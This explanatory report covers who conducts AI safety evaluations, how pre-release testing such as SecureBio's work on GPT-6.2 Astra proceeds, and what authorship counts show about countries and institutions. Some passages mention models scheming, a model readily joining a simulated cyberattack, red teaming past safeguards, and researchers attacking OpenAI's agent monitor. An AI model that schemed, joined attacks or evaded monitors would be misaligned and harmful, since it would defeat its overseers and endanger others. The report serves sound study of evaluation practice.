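# Who Does AI Safety Evaluation, Where, and How That Shapes Which Risks Are Measured

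## What safety evaluation work consists of

AI safety evaluation is the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities, harmful outputs and unwanted behaviour. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and software agents that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. Companies test their own models before releasing them. Outsiders also test some of these models, including small specialist organisations, government institutes, university researchers and people paid to write prompts or rate answers. These groups differ widely in access, knowledge and funding. Who does the testing affects which risks are measured, because a risk goes unmeasured until a group with the means to test for it decides to do so.

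### Four kinds of evaluation

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on a particular kind of harm. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) contains 542 biology questions. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks, because the answers could help someone misuse a pathogen, and should answer the other 144, which are harmless or only close to a dangerous topic. The 52 models tested refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the dangerous questions.

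Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful or unintended behaviour in order to find its weaknesses. A red teamer can drop an approach that fails and try another, where a benchmark asks every model the same thing. Before releasing its model GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to coax ideas for new biological threats out of a version without safeguards. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their verdict that the model did poorly at it. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release.)

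The term has no clear boundaries. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no agreement on the scope or structure of the practice, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that there is no sharp line between automated red teaming and benchmarking. How people define the work may depend partly on where they are employed. In the interviews behind *Organization Matters* (2025), red teamers at outsourcing firms described their job as simulating an adversary to find technical faults, while several other participants stressed catching harmful content before the public saw it.

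A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could carry out a highly damaging act, such as a cyberattack, or seriously help someone else do so. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, founded as the AI Safety Institute) describes a recent one in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and built a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in every time, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also cautions that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

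*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides social-impact evaluation into seven categories: stereotypes and bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content. Much of this work, such as estimating the carbon emissions from training a model, is not testing in the usual sense. Outsiders can look for stereotypes by putting questions to a model, but they cannot learn the developer's electricity costs or the moderators' wages that way. Reuel and colleagues observe that only the developer can report those with authority.

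### The five groups

Company teams do first-party evaluation, which means testing their own employer's models. They can see unreleased versions, training data and usage records. Everyone else does third-party evaluation, whoever pays for it. Independent evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind BioTIER, are private organisations that specialise in testing other people's models. Government institutes, such as AISI and the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, can add classified knowledge and staff with security clearances. University groups write and run tests as research, usually on publicly available versions of models.

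Paid annotators write, label or rate the text and images that companies use to train or test models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has separate sections on crowd workers and external testing. Annotators take part in evaluation, but they aren't evaluators in the sense that METR is, because someone else has usually chosen the risk and written the instructions.

### One evaluation from start to finish

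SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives dates for most of its steps, so it is a convenient case to follow.

The work begins with the choice of a risk. SecureBio chose biological misuse, the subject it exists to study. Large developers choose by written rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rules, under which the company tracks a capability only if someone can identify a causal path from it to severe harm. OpenAI then maintains a threat model for that capability, an account of how the harm would come about. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* similarly recommends that the firm's clients first imagine a scenario, such as a skilled programmer who writes ransomware with a model and sells it to criminals, and only then work out which abilities to test. This step requires subject expertise and,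 for some weapons risks, secret information, but no computing power or model. Any of the groups could do it on paper, but a company's choice has more force because the company has tied it to its own release decisions.

Next, someone has to write the test. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the BioTIER questions by hand, and each question had to pass three rounds of review. For another test, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, according to Turner. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts took five months to build Zero Energy. Companies, institutes, universities and independent evaluators can all do this work if they can hire or borrow the specialists. Language further limits who can do it. The BioTIER questions vary in tone from academic to casual to urgent, so that a model cannot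 pass by spotting alarming words. Doing the same in Swahili would require people who know both virology and how a worried or evasive Swahili speaker would put the question.

Evaluators also need access to the model. Once a model is public, anyone with an account and a modest budget can run a benchmark on it, but pre-deployment testing requires the developer's permission. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on October 26, 2026, about three weeks before the release on November 17. SecureBio received several versions of the model. One had the full safeguards that customers would get. Another lacked the separate filters that block dangerous biology. A third, which OpenAI calls "railfree", had neither the filters nor the refusals that models normally learn in training. If the developer keeps the model's parameters private, outsiders can get such a version only from the developer. Universities can strip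 the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone may download, but those are seldom the most capable.

Once testers have access, they try to draw out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation. A model may fail a task when asked plainly but succeed with better instructions, tools or more time. How much effort evaluators should make depends on which attackers they are worried about. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes that evaluators decide this in advance. To imitate a beginner, they might use only prompts that trick the model past its safeguards. To imitate an expert, they would also retrain the model on chosen examples and add supporting software. Imitating an expert requires engineers, computing power and deep access, which favours companies and the testers they admit. OpenAI offered SecureBio suggestions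 on elicitation, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. Computing is not always the main expense. The fastest successful attack on Zero Energy cost an estimated $50, far less than five months of expert labour.

Grading can be cheap or very expensive. For BioTIER, three small language models vote on whether a response contains the substance of what the user asked for, and they agreed about 96% of the time. This automated grading makes it practical to ask every model each question ten times. The three models do not check whether the answer is correct or would work in a laboratory. SecureBio needs virologists for that, and its own virologists assessed GPT-6.2 Astra by hand. Scores also need a baseline for comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a virology test, excluding the questions it refused, while human experts average 21.6%. Companies can use annotators to judge insults, tone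 or cultural offence, and fluency in the language may matter more for that work than a doctorate.

SecureBio sent OpenAI its first findings on October 30 and its final report on November 13, and published a summary on December 2. Developers report their own results in system cards, which may also include results from outside evaluators. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections for AISI and Apollo Research. Different companies' cards are hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* attributes this to differing methods, baselines and formats, and notes that European rules leave developers considerable discretion over all three. System cards also go out of date. When Marshall and colleagues repeated their benchmark within weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 28 percentage points more of the dangerous questions than before, and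 GPT-5.5 refused 15 points fewer. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) announced regular re-runs for this reason.

The last stage is the release decision, which in these cases belonged to the developer. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the filters off refused only 2.1% of the requests in one of SecureBio's tests of hazardous assistance. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. More often, a result affects the decision by placing a model above or below a threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, placed an earlier model above the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which obliged the company to add stronger safeguards. Anthropic judged in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 might help people make known biological or chemical weapons but not new ones, so it gave the model the same protections as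 its predecessor. The developers released all three models with safeguards that the evaluations had helped to set.

### Writing, running and interpreting a test

The work of a single safety evaluation can be split among several organizations. AISI wrote and ran Zero Energy, but OpenAI decides what to do about the result. SecureBio wrote BioTIER and offers it to developers to run themselves. The published study used Inspect, software from AISI, to run BioTIER.

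Interpretation is the part of a safety evaluation most likely to be missing. The company Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. OpenAI reported the exercise in its system card, in a passage that Turner quotes, but conceded that it had no threshold yet for what would be worrying, so nobody has settled what the result means.

Interpreting a benchmark score takes some knowledge of statistics as well as biology, because a test that finds no harmful answers can still miss rare harms. If a model gives no harmful answer in 1,000 independent trials, its harm rate is unlikely to be above about 3 in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. But a model with a harm rate of one in a million would nearly always pass the same test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight sets of tests on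 this basis and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophes.

### Who should write which test

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide who should develop a given test. It considers four arrangements: a government institute develops the test alone, the institute develops it with contracted experts, outside organisations develop it on grants, or AI companies develop it themselves. The first step is to identify which actors are capable of developing the test. The second is to choose the most suitable of them, given their speed, their independence and whether a public body could detect a bad test if they produced one.

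The memo's summary mentions nine criteria, but its text numbers only eight, which the table applies to two tests. The first checks whether a model will give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, and its designers have deep access to the model. Thurnherr and colleagues work through this case in the memo but do not rate it on every criterion. The second checks for bias in hiring advice by showing a model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This case is not in the memo, so the right-hand column extends the memo's reasoning to it.

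| Criterion | Biological-weapons instructions | Bias in hiring advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Rare specialists in weapons and pathogens | Knowledge of job discrimination and of what names signal locally |
| Sensitive information | Possibly classified | None |
| Urgency | High if models may soon give real help and no good test exists | High where employers already use such advice |
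| Incentives to prevent the harm | Weak for a company, since most of the damage would fall on others | Mixed, since a company risks embarrassment and lawsuits |
| Access to the model | Extensive, including versions without safeguards | The public version is enough to start |
| Cost of development | High | Low |
| Skill in the method | Advanced elicitation | Ordinary experimental design |
| Ease of checking the test | Hard, because the details must stay secret | Easy, because others can repeat it |

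Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that government institutes should do the weapons test in-house. By contrast, universities and independent evaluators are clearly capable of doing the hiring test, and a small grant would cover it. A company could also write a hiring test. It would have a motive to make the test easy, but outsiders could catch this by repeating the experiment.

Who should run a test depends on more than its subject. Thurnherr and colleagues also consider a study that tests whether a model helps people towards a biological weapon by measuring how well they do with its assistance, using only unclassified information. They would give this study to several outside organisations on public grants, and perhaps require companies to do it as well. They warn against exaggerating the need for security clearances, since much of the work on biological risk requires none. SecureBio's assessment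 of GPT-6.2 Astra partly supports this. SecureBio, a private organisation, tested a version with no biological safeguards, and its findings led OpenAI to change another version.

The criteria sort work that somebody already wants done, but they cannot make anyone take up a test. The hiring test is inexpensive and almost anyone can run it, which also means that it is no one's particular job. It also needs different versions for different places. An employer in India may read caste from a surname that a researcher in California would not recognize as a signal and so would have no reason to include.

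## What authorship records show about countries and institutions

People who publish a test usually list their names and employers. Researchers have used these records to count how many benchmarks and safety papers come from each country and institution. The counts cover different sets of papers and divide credit for joint work differently, and some of the most striking figures are less reliable than they look.

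### Influence over benchmarks

*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) estimates that the United States, China and the United Kingdom produce 83% of benchmarks for language models, while twenty countries with small shares together produce less than 10%.

They also report a Gini coefficient of 0.89 for influence over benchmarks. The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one member of a large group has everything. It equals the average gap between two members picked at random (the same one may be picked twice), divided by twice the average amount per member. For comparison, most countries have a Gini coefficient for income between about 0.25 and 0.6.

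Influence here means attention. Each benchmark gets a score,

a = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 log(1 + GitHub stars),

where a star is a bookmark that users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to a project. Cebrian and colleagues divide the score equally among the institutions of the benchmark's authors. An institution's influence is the sum of its portions from all its benchmarks.

Suppose a benchmark has 999 citations and 9,999 stars, and its authors come from a university and a company. With base-10 logarithms, it scores 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 4, so the university and the company get 2 each. A second benchmark has 9 citations and 99 stars, and its authors come from the same university and two small institutes. It scores 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, so each of the three gets 0.5. In total, the university has 2.5, the company has 2 and each institute has 0.5. The university therefore has 45% of all the influence,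 and the Gini coefficient for the four institutions is 0.34. Using a different base for the logarithms would not change the university's share or the Gini coefficient.

The more famous benchmark has 111 times as many citations as the other but less than three times the score. Because the logarithms shrink differences in citations, an institution reaches a high total mainly by helping to write many benchmarks, each with few partners, rather than one famous benchmark.

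Cebrian and colleagues find that, among 424 institutions, the top institution holds about 31% of the influence and the next two hold 9.4% and 8.3%. More than 300 hold less than 0.1% each. The pattern does not depend on how heavily stars are weighted. Adjusting for benchmark age lowers the Gini coefficient by only 4% to 14%, even though older benchmarks have had longer to collect citations.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The text gives 0.89 as the Gini coefficient for institutions, but a chart gives almost the same number for countries, and a table of robustness checks starts from 0.675. The paper also reports a Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares, of 0.042. An institution with a 31% share would alone add 0.31² = 0.096, more than the reported total. An index of 0.042 means no institution could hold more than about 20%. Influence is unequal on any of these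 figures, but the 0.89 is unreliable.

The affiliations are also partly guesswork. Cebrian and colleagues prompted a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with each author's name and the paper's title and year to get the author's institution and country. They used the countries it returned without changing them. "Unknown / unlisted" ranks seventh in their list of the best-connected institutions, ahead of OpenAI. Where the model had no information about an obscure author, it may well have returned a famous university instead, which would exaggerate the concentration.

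The sample comes from a registry kept by the company Evidently AI, which lists 248 benchmarks of every kind, including coding and reasoning, not just safety. Only 134 had their paper, code and data all public under an open licence, a requirement that Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge favours projects in English. Of the 134, 13 test for bias and 4 for toxic language. The 83% therefore describes who writes tests for language models in general, and the figure for safety tests could be higher or lower.

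Cebrian and colleagues built a simple simulation to see what might cause such concentration. Evaluators arrive one at a time, and each either publishes a new benchmark or picks an existing one. They prefer popular benchmarks but avoid overused ones, which developers may have learned to beat. When no one published a new benchmark, one existing benchmark took over, however strongly the evaluators disliked overused ones. About one new benchmark for every ten thousand arrivals was enough to break the monopoly. The simulated evaluators have no country or employer, so the simulation might explain why a few benchmarks dominate, but not why Americans wrote so many of them.

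### Open safety datasets

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) is a better source on safety. It reviews 144 datasets, published between June 2018 and December 2024, that anyone can download to test or improve the safety of language models. It takes affiliations from the publications and counts a dataset once for every institution with an author on it.

Authors from 156 institutions contributed to the datasets, and 101 of those institutions contributed to only one. Stanford University and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, contributed to 15 datasets each. The University of California, Berkeley contributed to 14, and the University of Washington and Meta to 13 each. Among the twenty most prolific organisations, Röttger and colleagues name only four outside the United States: Bocconi University in Milan with 11 datasets, Oxford with 5, and the Chinese University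 of Hong Kong and Tsinghua University in Beijing with 4 each. The Chinese company Alibaba also had 4.

Bocconi's high rank probably reflects how the sample was collected, since three of the review's four authors work there. They began with 44 datasets they already knew, then advertised the list on Twitter and Reddit, which brought in 51 more, and found the last 49 by following references. A team in Beijing that began with its own reading and asked for suggestions on Chinese platforms would probably have found more Chinese datasets. American universities would probably still have ranked at the top with a different starting point.

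Authors from universities and non-profits wrote 48% of the datasets without company co-authors, and company teams wrote 21% alone. The two groups wrote the other 31% together, so companies contributed to just over half of the datasets.

Dataset topics changed as companies became more involved. Of the 25 datasets published up to 2021, 14 tested for social biases, mostly gender bias. Datasets covering many kinds of harm became prominent in 2022, which Röttger and colleagues attribute to companies. Anthropic released two large collections of red-teaming conversations, and Meta published two datasets. This is some evidence that new authors test for new risks. But language models were also becoming much better at open-ended conversation in those years, which would have given anyone a reason to test for more kinds of harm.

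The review is now two years old. Its obvious successor, *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released up to 2026. It counts them by language (165 are in English only), place of publication and whether they are still maintained. It does not count them by their authors' countries or institutions, so it does not update the review's figures on authorship.

### Safety articles by country

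Datasets are a small part of safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts research articles of all kinds. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Of these, 30% had an author at an American organisation, 18% in Europe and 12% in China.

ETO defines safety research very broadly, as any research on making AI systems do their job in real conditions with few harmful side effects, and uses a machine-learning model to pick out the articles that fit. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which presented an earlier version of the count, lists algorithmic fairness, explainable models and data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data) among the prominent themes. Relatively little of the research counted is evaluation of chatbots. In the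 newest figures, the ten companies with the most safety articles include IBM and the German engineering firm Bosch, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

The count leaves out articles that have neither a title nor an abstract in English. ETO's *Documentation* explains that Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain. These omissions make China's total too low and, by lowering the worldwide total, make every other country's percentage too high. The error could be large. In the 2018–2023 count, the percentages imply about 13,500 articles with American authors and 5,400 with Chinese ones. If another 8,100 safety articles had appeared only in Chinese, the two countries would have had equal totals. ETO cannot tell how many such articles there were.

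An article by one author in Texas and one in Tokyo counts fully for both the United States and Japan. The employer named on the article determines the country, so a Brazilian researcher at Berkeley counts as American. Articles with no recorded affiliation count toward the worldwide total but not toward any country, which lowers every country's percentage.

ETO has since extended the data to 2024. The table shows all three versions of the count, with separate columns for the most-cited tenth of each year's articles.

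| Years covered | United States, all articles | China, all articles | United States, most cited | China, most cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The American share appears to have halved in two updates, but the periods covered overlap so heavily that part of the fall must come from changes in the data rather than in research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate affiliation data and a wider classification of research fields in the latest version.

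Comparisons within one version of the data are safer than comparisons across versions. In the latest version, ETO counts 11,829 articles with American authors and 6,772 with Chinese authors. Between 2019 and 2024, American output grew by 66% and Chinese output by 365%. India's grew by 1,481% and is now close to Britain's, though Indian articles average 13 citations against 48 for American ones. Carnegie Mellon University has the most articles of any institution, with 646, followed by Tsinghua with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Tsinghua ranks first among the most-cited articles. China is catching up quickly even in these counts, which leave out articles published only in Chinese.

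### Papers at the main conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at a few selective conferences, so counting only the papers accepted there gives a narrower measure. A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three of these conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026, except for NeurIPS 2026. Using titles and abstracts, the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash classified 2,328 papers as AI safety, with separate classes for fairness, explainability and general reliability. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026.

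A minority of these papers are evaluations. The largest subfield is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, with 657 papers. Training models to behave as intended follows with 457, and robustness to deliberately misleading inputs with 298. Red teaming (286 papers) and dangerous-capability evaluation (55) together make up about 15% of the total. Only three papers have biological risk as their main subject, although some of the 55 may touch on it. Companies, government institutes and specialists such as SecureBio do a great deal of testing for biological misuse, but they mostly publish the results in system cards and their own reports, so conference papers greatly understate the amount of work on the subject.

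A search of the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders found at least one in about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available text. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. If each paper counts only for the organisation that led it, MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, comes first with 48. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, has 46, but the rules for deciding who led a paper were looser for Mila than for the companies. The funder Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and no other philanthropic funder appears in more than 10.

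In 2019, five of the nine conference papers on safety had a visible link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 out of 954 did. Papers with no such link made up about 85% of the growth between those years. The search will have missed some links, because it looked only at a fixed list of names and the beginning of the acknowledgements, but it would have to have missed hundreds of papers in 2026 alone to reverse the result. The dedicated organisations may still have made safety a respectable subject for other research groups.

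This classification records organisations but not countries. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI by the Stanford research institute HAI, counts papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences by country, using a search for keywords about safety, security, fairness, privacy and transparency. The United States led in 2024, with 788 papers to China's 322, but China led in 2025, with 812 to the United States' 394.

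Stanford HAI considers the reversal consistent with China's lead in AI publications generally. Its direction matches ETO's growth rates, but its size is suspicious. The American count fell by exactly half in a year when the number of papers grew by 19%. Research groups seldom halve their output in a year, so a change in how the papers were matched to countries seems at least as likely as a real decline. The United States is still ahead in the total for 2019 to 2025.

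The two conference counts also show different growth. In Stanford HAI's count, responsible-AI papers have stayed at about 8% of the papers at the general conferences since 2019, while the other classification shows safety rising about twenty-five-fold. Different definitions, particularly whether fairness counts as safety, probably explain most of the gap. Computer scientists were already writing about fairness and privacy in 2019, but few were yet red teaming language models or studying whether a model might deceive its developers.

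### Companies, universities and the links between them

Whether companies or universities lead the field depends on whether one counts papers or citations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five large AI companies with six American universities. Of the 1,178 papers it found on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, 795 came from the universities and 383 from the companies. The study divided credit by authors, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got half the paper and half its citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities.

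The companies and universities also write about different topics. Work on ethics and bias was far more prominent in the universities' citations. The universities produced 53 papers on misinformation and the companies 8, with credit for joint papers divided, although the universities' lead in generative AI research overall was only a little over two to one. All six universities are American, so these figures do not cover European or Asian ones.

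Co-authorship is another way to measure an institution's position. *What holds AI safety together?*, by doctoral students at Columbia University, maps the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, a total of 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. A paper with *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another creates a link of strength ln(1 + *ab*) between the two, so five authors from each make a stronger link (3.3) than nine from one and one from the other (2.3). The paper then ranks institutions by a measure that places an institution near the top if its partners are also near the top.

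Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers of any institutions in the sample, but leading universities ranked well above them for connections to other institutions, because the companies' researchers write more with one another. More than 95% of the institutions were connected through some chain of joint papers. Fewer than a tenth of the authors had listed different employers on different papers, but they made up over 60% of the authors who most often linked otherwise separate groups. Most had moved between universities and companies in mid-career.

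The students chose the 200 papers by hand from reading lists, a textbook, online forums and social media, aiming for the works that people in the field consider canonical. The map therefore reflects the field's view of its own work. One reader of the draft pointed out that MATS alone has contributed to about 185 papers. The students acknowledged that fellows on such programmes might list their university as their affiliation, which could partly explain why universities appear so central.

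A much larger network avoids this selection problem. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They define safety as work on robustness, control and possible catastrophes, and ethics as work on fairness, accountability and present harms. They report that 83.1% of collaborations are within one of the two fields, and that 5% of the papers provide more than 85% of the connections between them.

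The separation is real but probably smaller than 83.1% suggests. Roytburg and Miller also report 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The three figures are consistent if the calculation leaves out everyone who has published on both subjects, who make up half of the authors in the network. Still, among those who keep to one subject, people who study catastrophic misuse seldom write papers with people who study discrimination. Fewer people are suited to write a test that needs both kinds of knowledge, such as one for whether a model's safeguards work equally well for speakers of different dialects, than a test that needs only one.

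### Agreement between the counts, and the work they miss

Every count that records countries puts the United States first over its full period, although their methods differ. Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon are near the top whether one counts benchmarks, safety datasets or articles. No published list of leading institutions includes one from Africa or Latin America. A very large number of institutions have contributed once or twice. China's position is much less certain, because it does worst in the counts that are worst at finding Chinese work. It has a handful of the safety datasets that Röttger and colleagues found, a solid second place in ETO's articles and possibly first place at the 2025 conferences.

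Authorship records all start from published papers, and much of the testing that companies do never becomes a paper. ETO warns that it cannot estimate how much research stays hidden or how including it would change its figures. A July 2024 review by Röttger and colleagues gives some idea of the scale. It covered the announcements and technical reports for 29 leading models. Developers reported safety results for 16 of them, and 11 of those 16 were tested on undisclosed data. Only 14 of the open safety datasets appeared in the 29 releases. A university can therefore be among the most prolific authors of safety datasets and have little effect on the tests that a model has to pass before release.

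Authorship counts can miss even the companies' public work. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open index of research, so they collected them from the company's website. They left out system cards, where companies report most of their safety testing. They also found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, and cited reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. If a company tested more but published less, an authorship count would make it look as if it were losing interest in safety.

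These omissions almost certainly make companies look less important than they are. The effect on countries is harder to guess, because American and Chinese developers both test in private. Authorship records also tend to miss the outside specialists whom companies hire or invite. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to change a version of the model, but the results went into a report to the company and a public summary, neither of which these counts include.

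## AI companies and the outside evaluators they admit

The company that builds a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) tests it first and decides which outsiders may test it before release and on what terms. Some of those terms became public in 2026 and show how much control the companies keep.

### From internal tests to the release decision

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large AI developers, divides its members' work into two assessments by company staff, one of what dangerous things a model can do and one of whether the safeguards are adequate. Outsiders may help with either by confirming a result, using a different method or supplying knowledge that the company lacks. The companies' promises to use outside evaluation are loose. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three of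 their safety policies, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind offer it "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

In this internal phase, the company chooses every test, and outsiders learn the results only if the company reports them. Internal tests can also miss serious problems. Charnock and colleagues mention a model called Hacker-Opus, in which Anthropic's automated tests detected no severe misalignment (a serious tendency to act against its developers' intentions). But the model showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated cyberattack.

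The next people to see a model are often invited experts, whom OpenAI has used since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company chooses them. Internal teams generally set the first priorities for testing, because they have seen the early results and know what the model is likely to be good at. OpenAI then looks for people with relevant expertise. For GPT-4 it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model would act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. The recruits may be individuals, academic groups or firms that specialise in red teaming, and they can add to the list of risks during testing.

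OpenAI decides which version of the model outside red teamers get. Testing an early version without safeguards shows the model's underlying abilities, but the findings may be out of date by release. Testing a version with safeguards shows which of them a determined user could get around. Some red teamers explore freely, while others work from a list of risks and a description of the likely attacker. They usually record each prompt and response, the kind of harm, and how severe they think it is.

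OpenAI's staff then check whether an existing company policy covers each example and, if so, whether the model's response breaks that policy. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. The company therefore decides whether a new problem that a red teamer raises counts as a harm.

Some red-team findings become permanent tests. Red teamers found ways to make DALL-E 3 produce misleading images, sexual content and images of self-harm. For some of these topics, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs and check whether the system refused each request or rewrote it safely. This is a sensible way to extend human red teaming, which is slow and expensive, but gaps in the original group can persist. If nobody in the group spoke Hausa, the automated test probably won't contain prompts that only a Hausa speaker would think of.

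Specialist evaluators have more independence than invited experts because they usually bring their own tests. Most of them reach the model through an API, a connection that lets their software send it requests, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. They normally show their results to the company before anyone else, and their agreement with the company determines whether they can publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, the evaluator METR obtained confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI without giving them the right to approve the text, according to Charnock and colleagues. The published report still leaves out some supporting context and does not mark every omission.

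The developer chooses which outside findings go into the system card. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 5 both cover outside testing, but a reader cannot tell from either card whether the company gave other evaluators access and left their findings out. A separate report by the evaluator is a better check, though SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra came out only after the model's release.

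The company also makes the release decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' written safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The policies tend to use phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development. They also often leave unclear who has the final say or a veto, so evaluators who report a worrying result often can't know who, if anyone, must act on it. The scores reflect written commitments, and a company may be more careful in practice than its score suggests.

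### Four independent evaluators

METR, based in Berkeley, California, studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether they misbehave. It says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It has recently moved beyond testing models. In October and November 2026, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It also described how one of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation in Berkeley, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several vulnerabilities that were new to OpenAI.

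Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, distinguishes between producing facts, for example by testing a model, and analysing existing evidence, such as a company's risk report. METR does both, but Shlegeris is not sure that any organisation should, because the skills may be very different.

Apollo Research, in London, specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Shlegeris classifies some of its best-known tests as relying on no confidential information from companies. Apollo has since had much deeper access. For a study published in July 2026, Apollo and OpenAI examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training, which outsiders almost never see. Apollo has also proposed that developers run evaluators' tests on unfinished models. Charnock and colleagues like this idea because the tests could run alongside training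 without delaying a release.

SecureBio, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested GPT-6.2 Astra for biological misuse with and without safeguards. Irregular, a commercial cybersecurity firm founded in Israel as Pattern Labs, advises AI companies on how to design evaluations and also runs evaluations itself.

All four organisations began in the United States, Britain or Israel, and none specialises in discrimination, privacy or other social impacts. Few others could replace them at short notice. Charnock and colleagues expect the small number of qualified evaluators to constrain any expansion of outside testing.

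### What evaluation reports leave out

Readers of an evaluation need to know how much the evaluators could see and whether they had a reason to be lenient with the company. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. They gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine aspects, such as scope, methods and the evaluators' access. The points measure how fully the report disclosed each aspect, not the quality of the evaluation itself.

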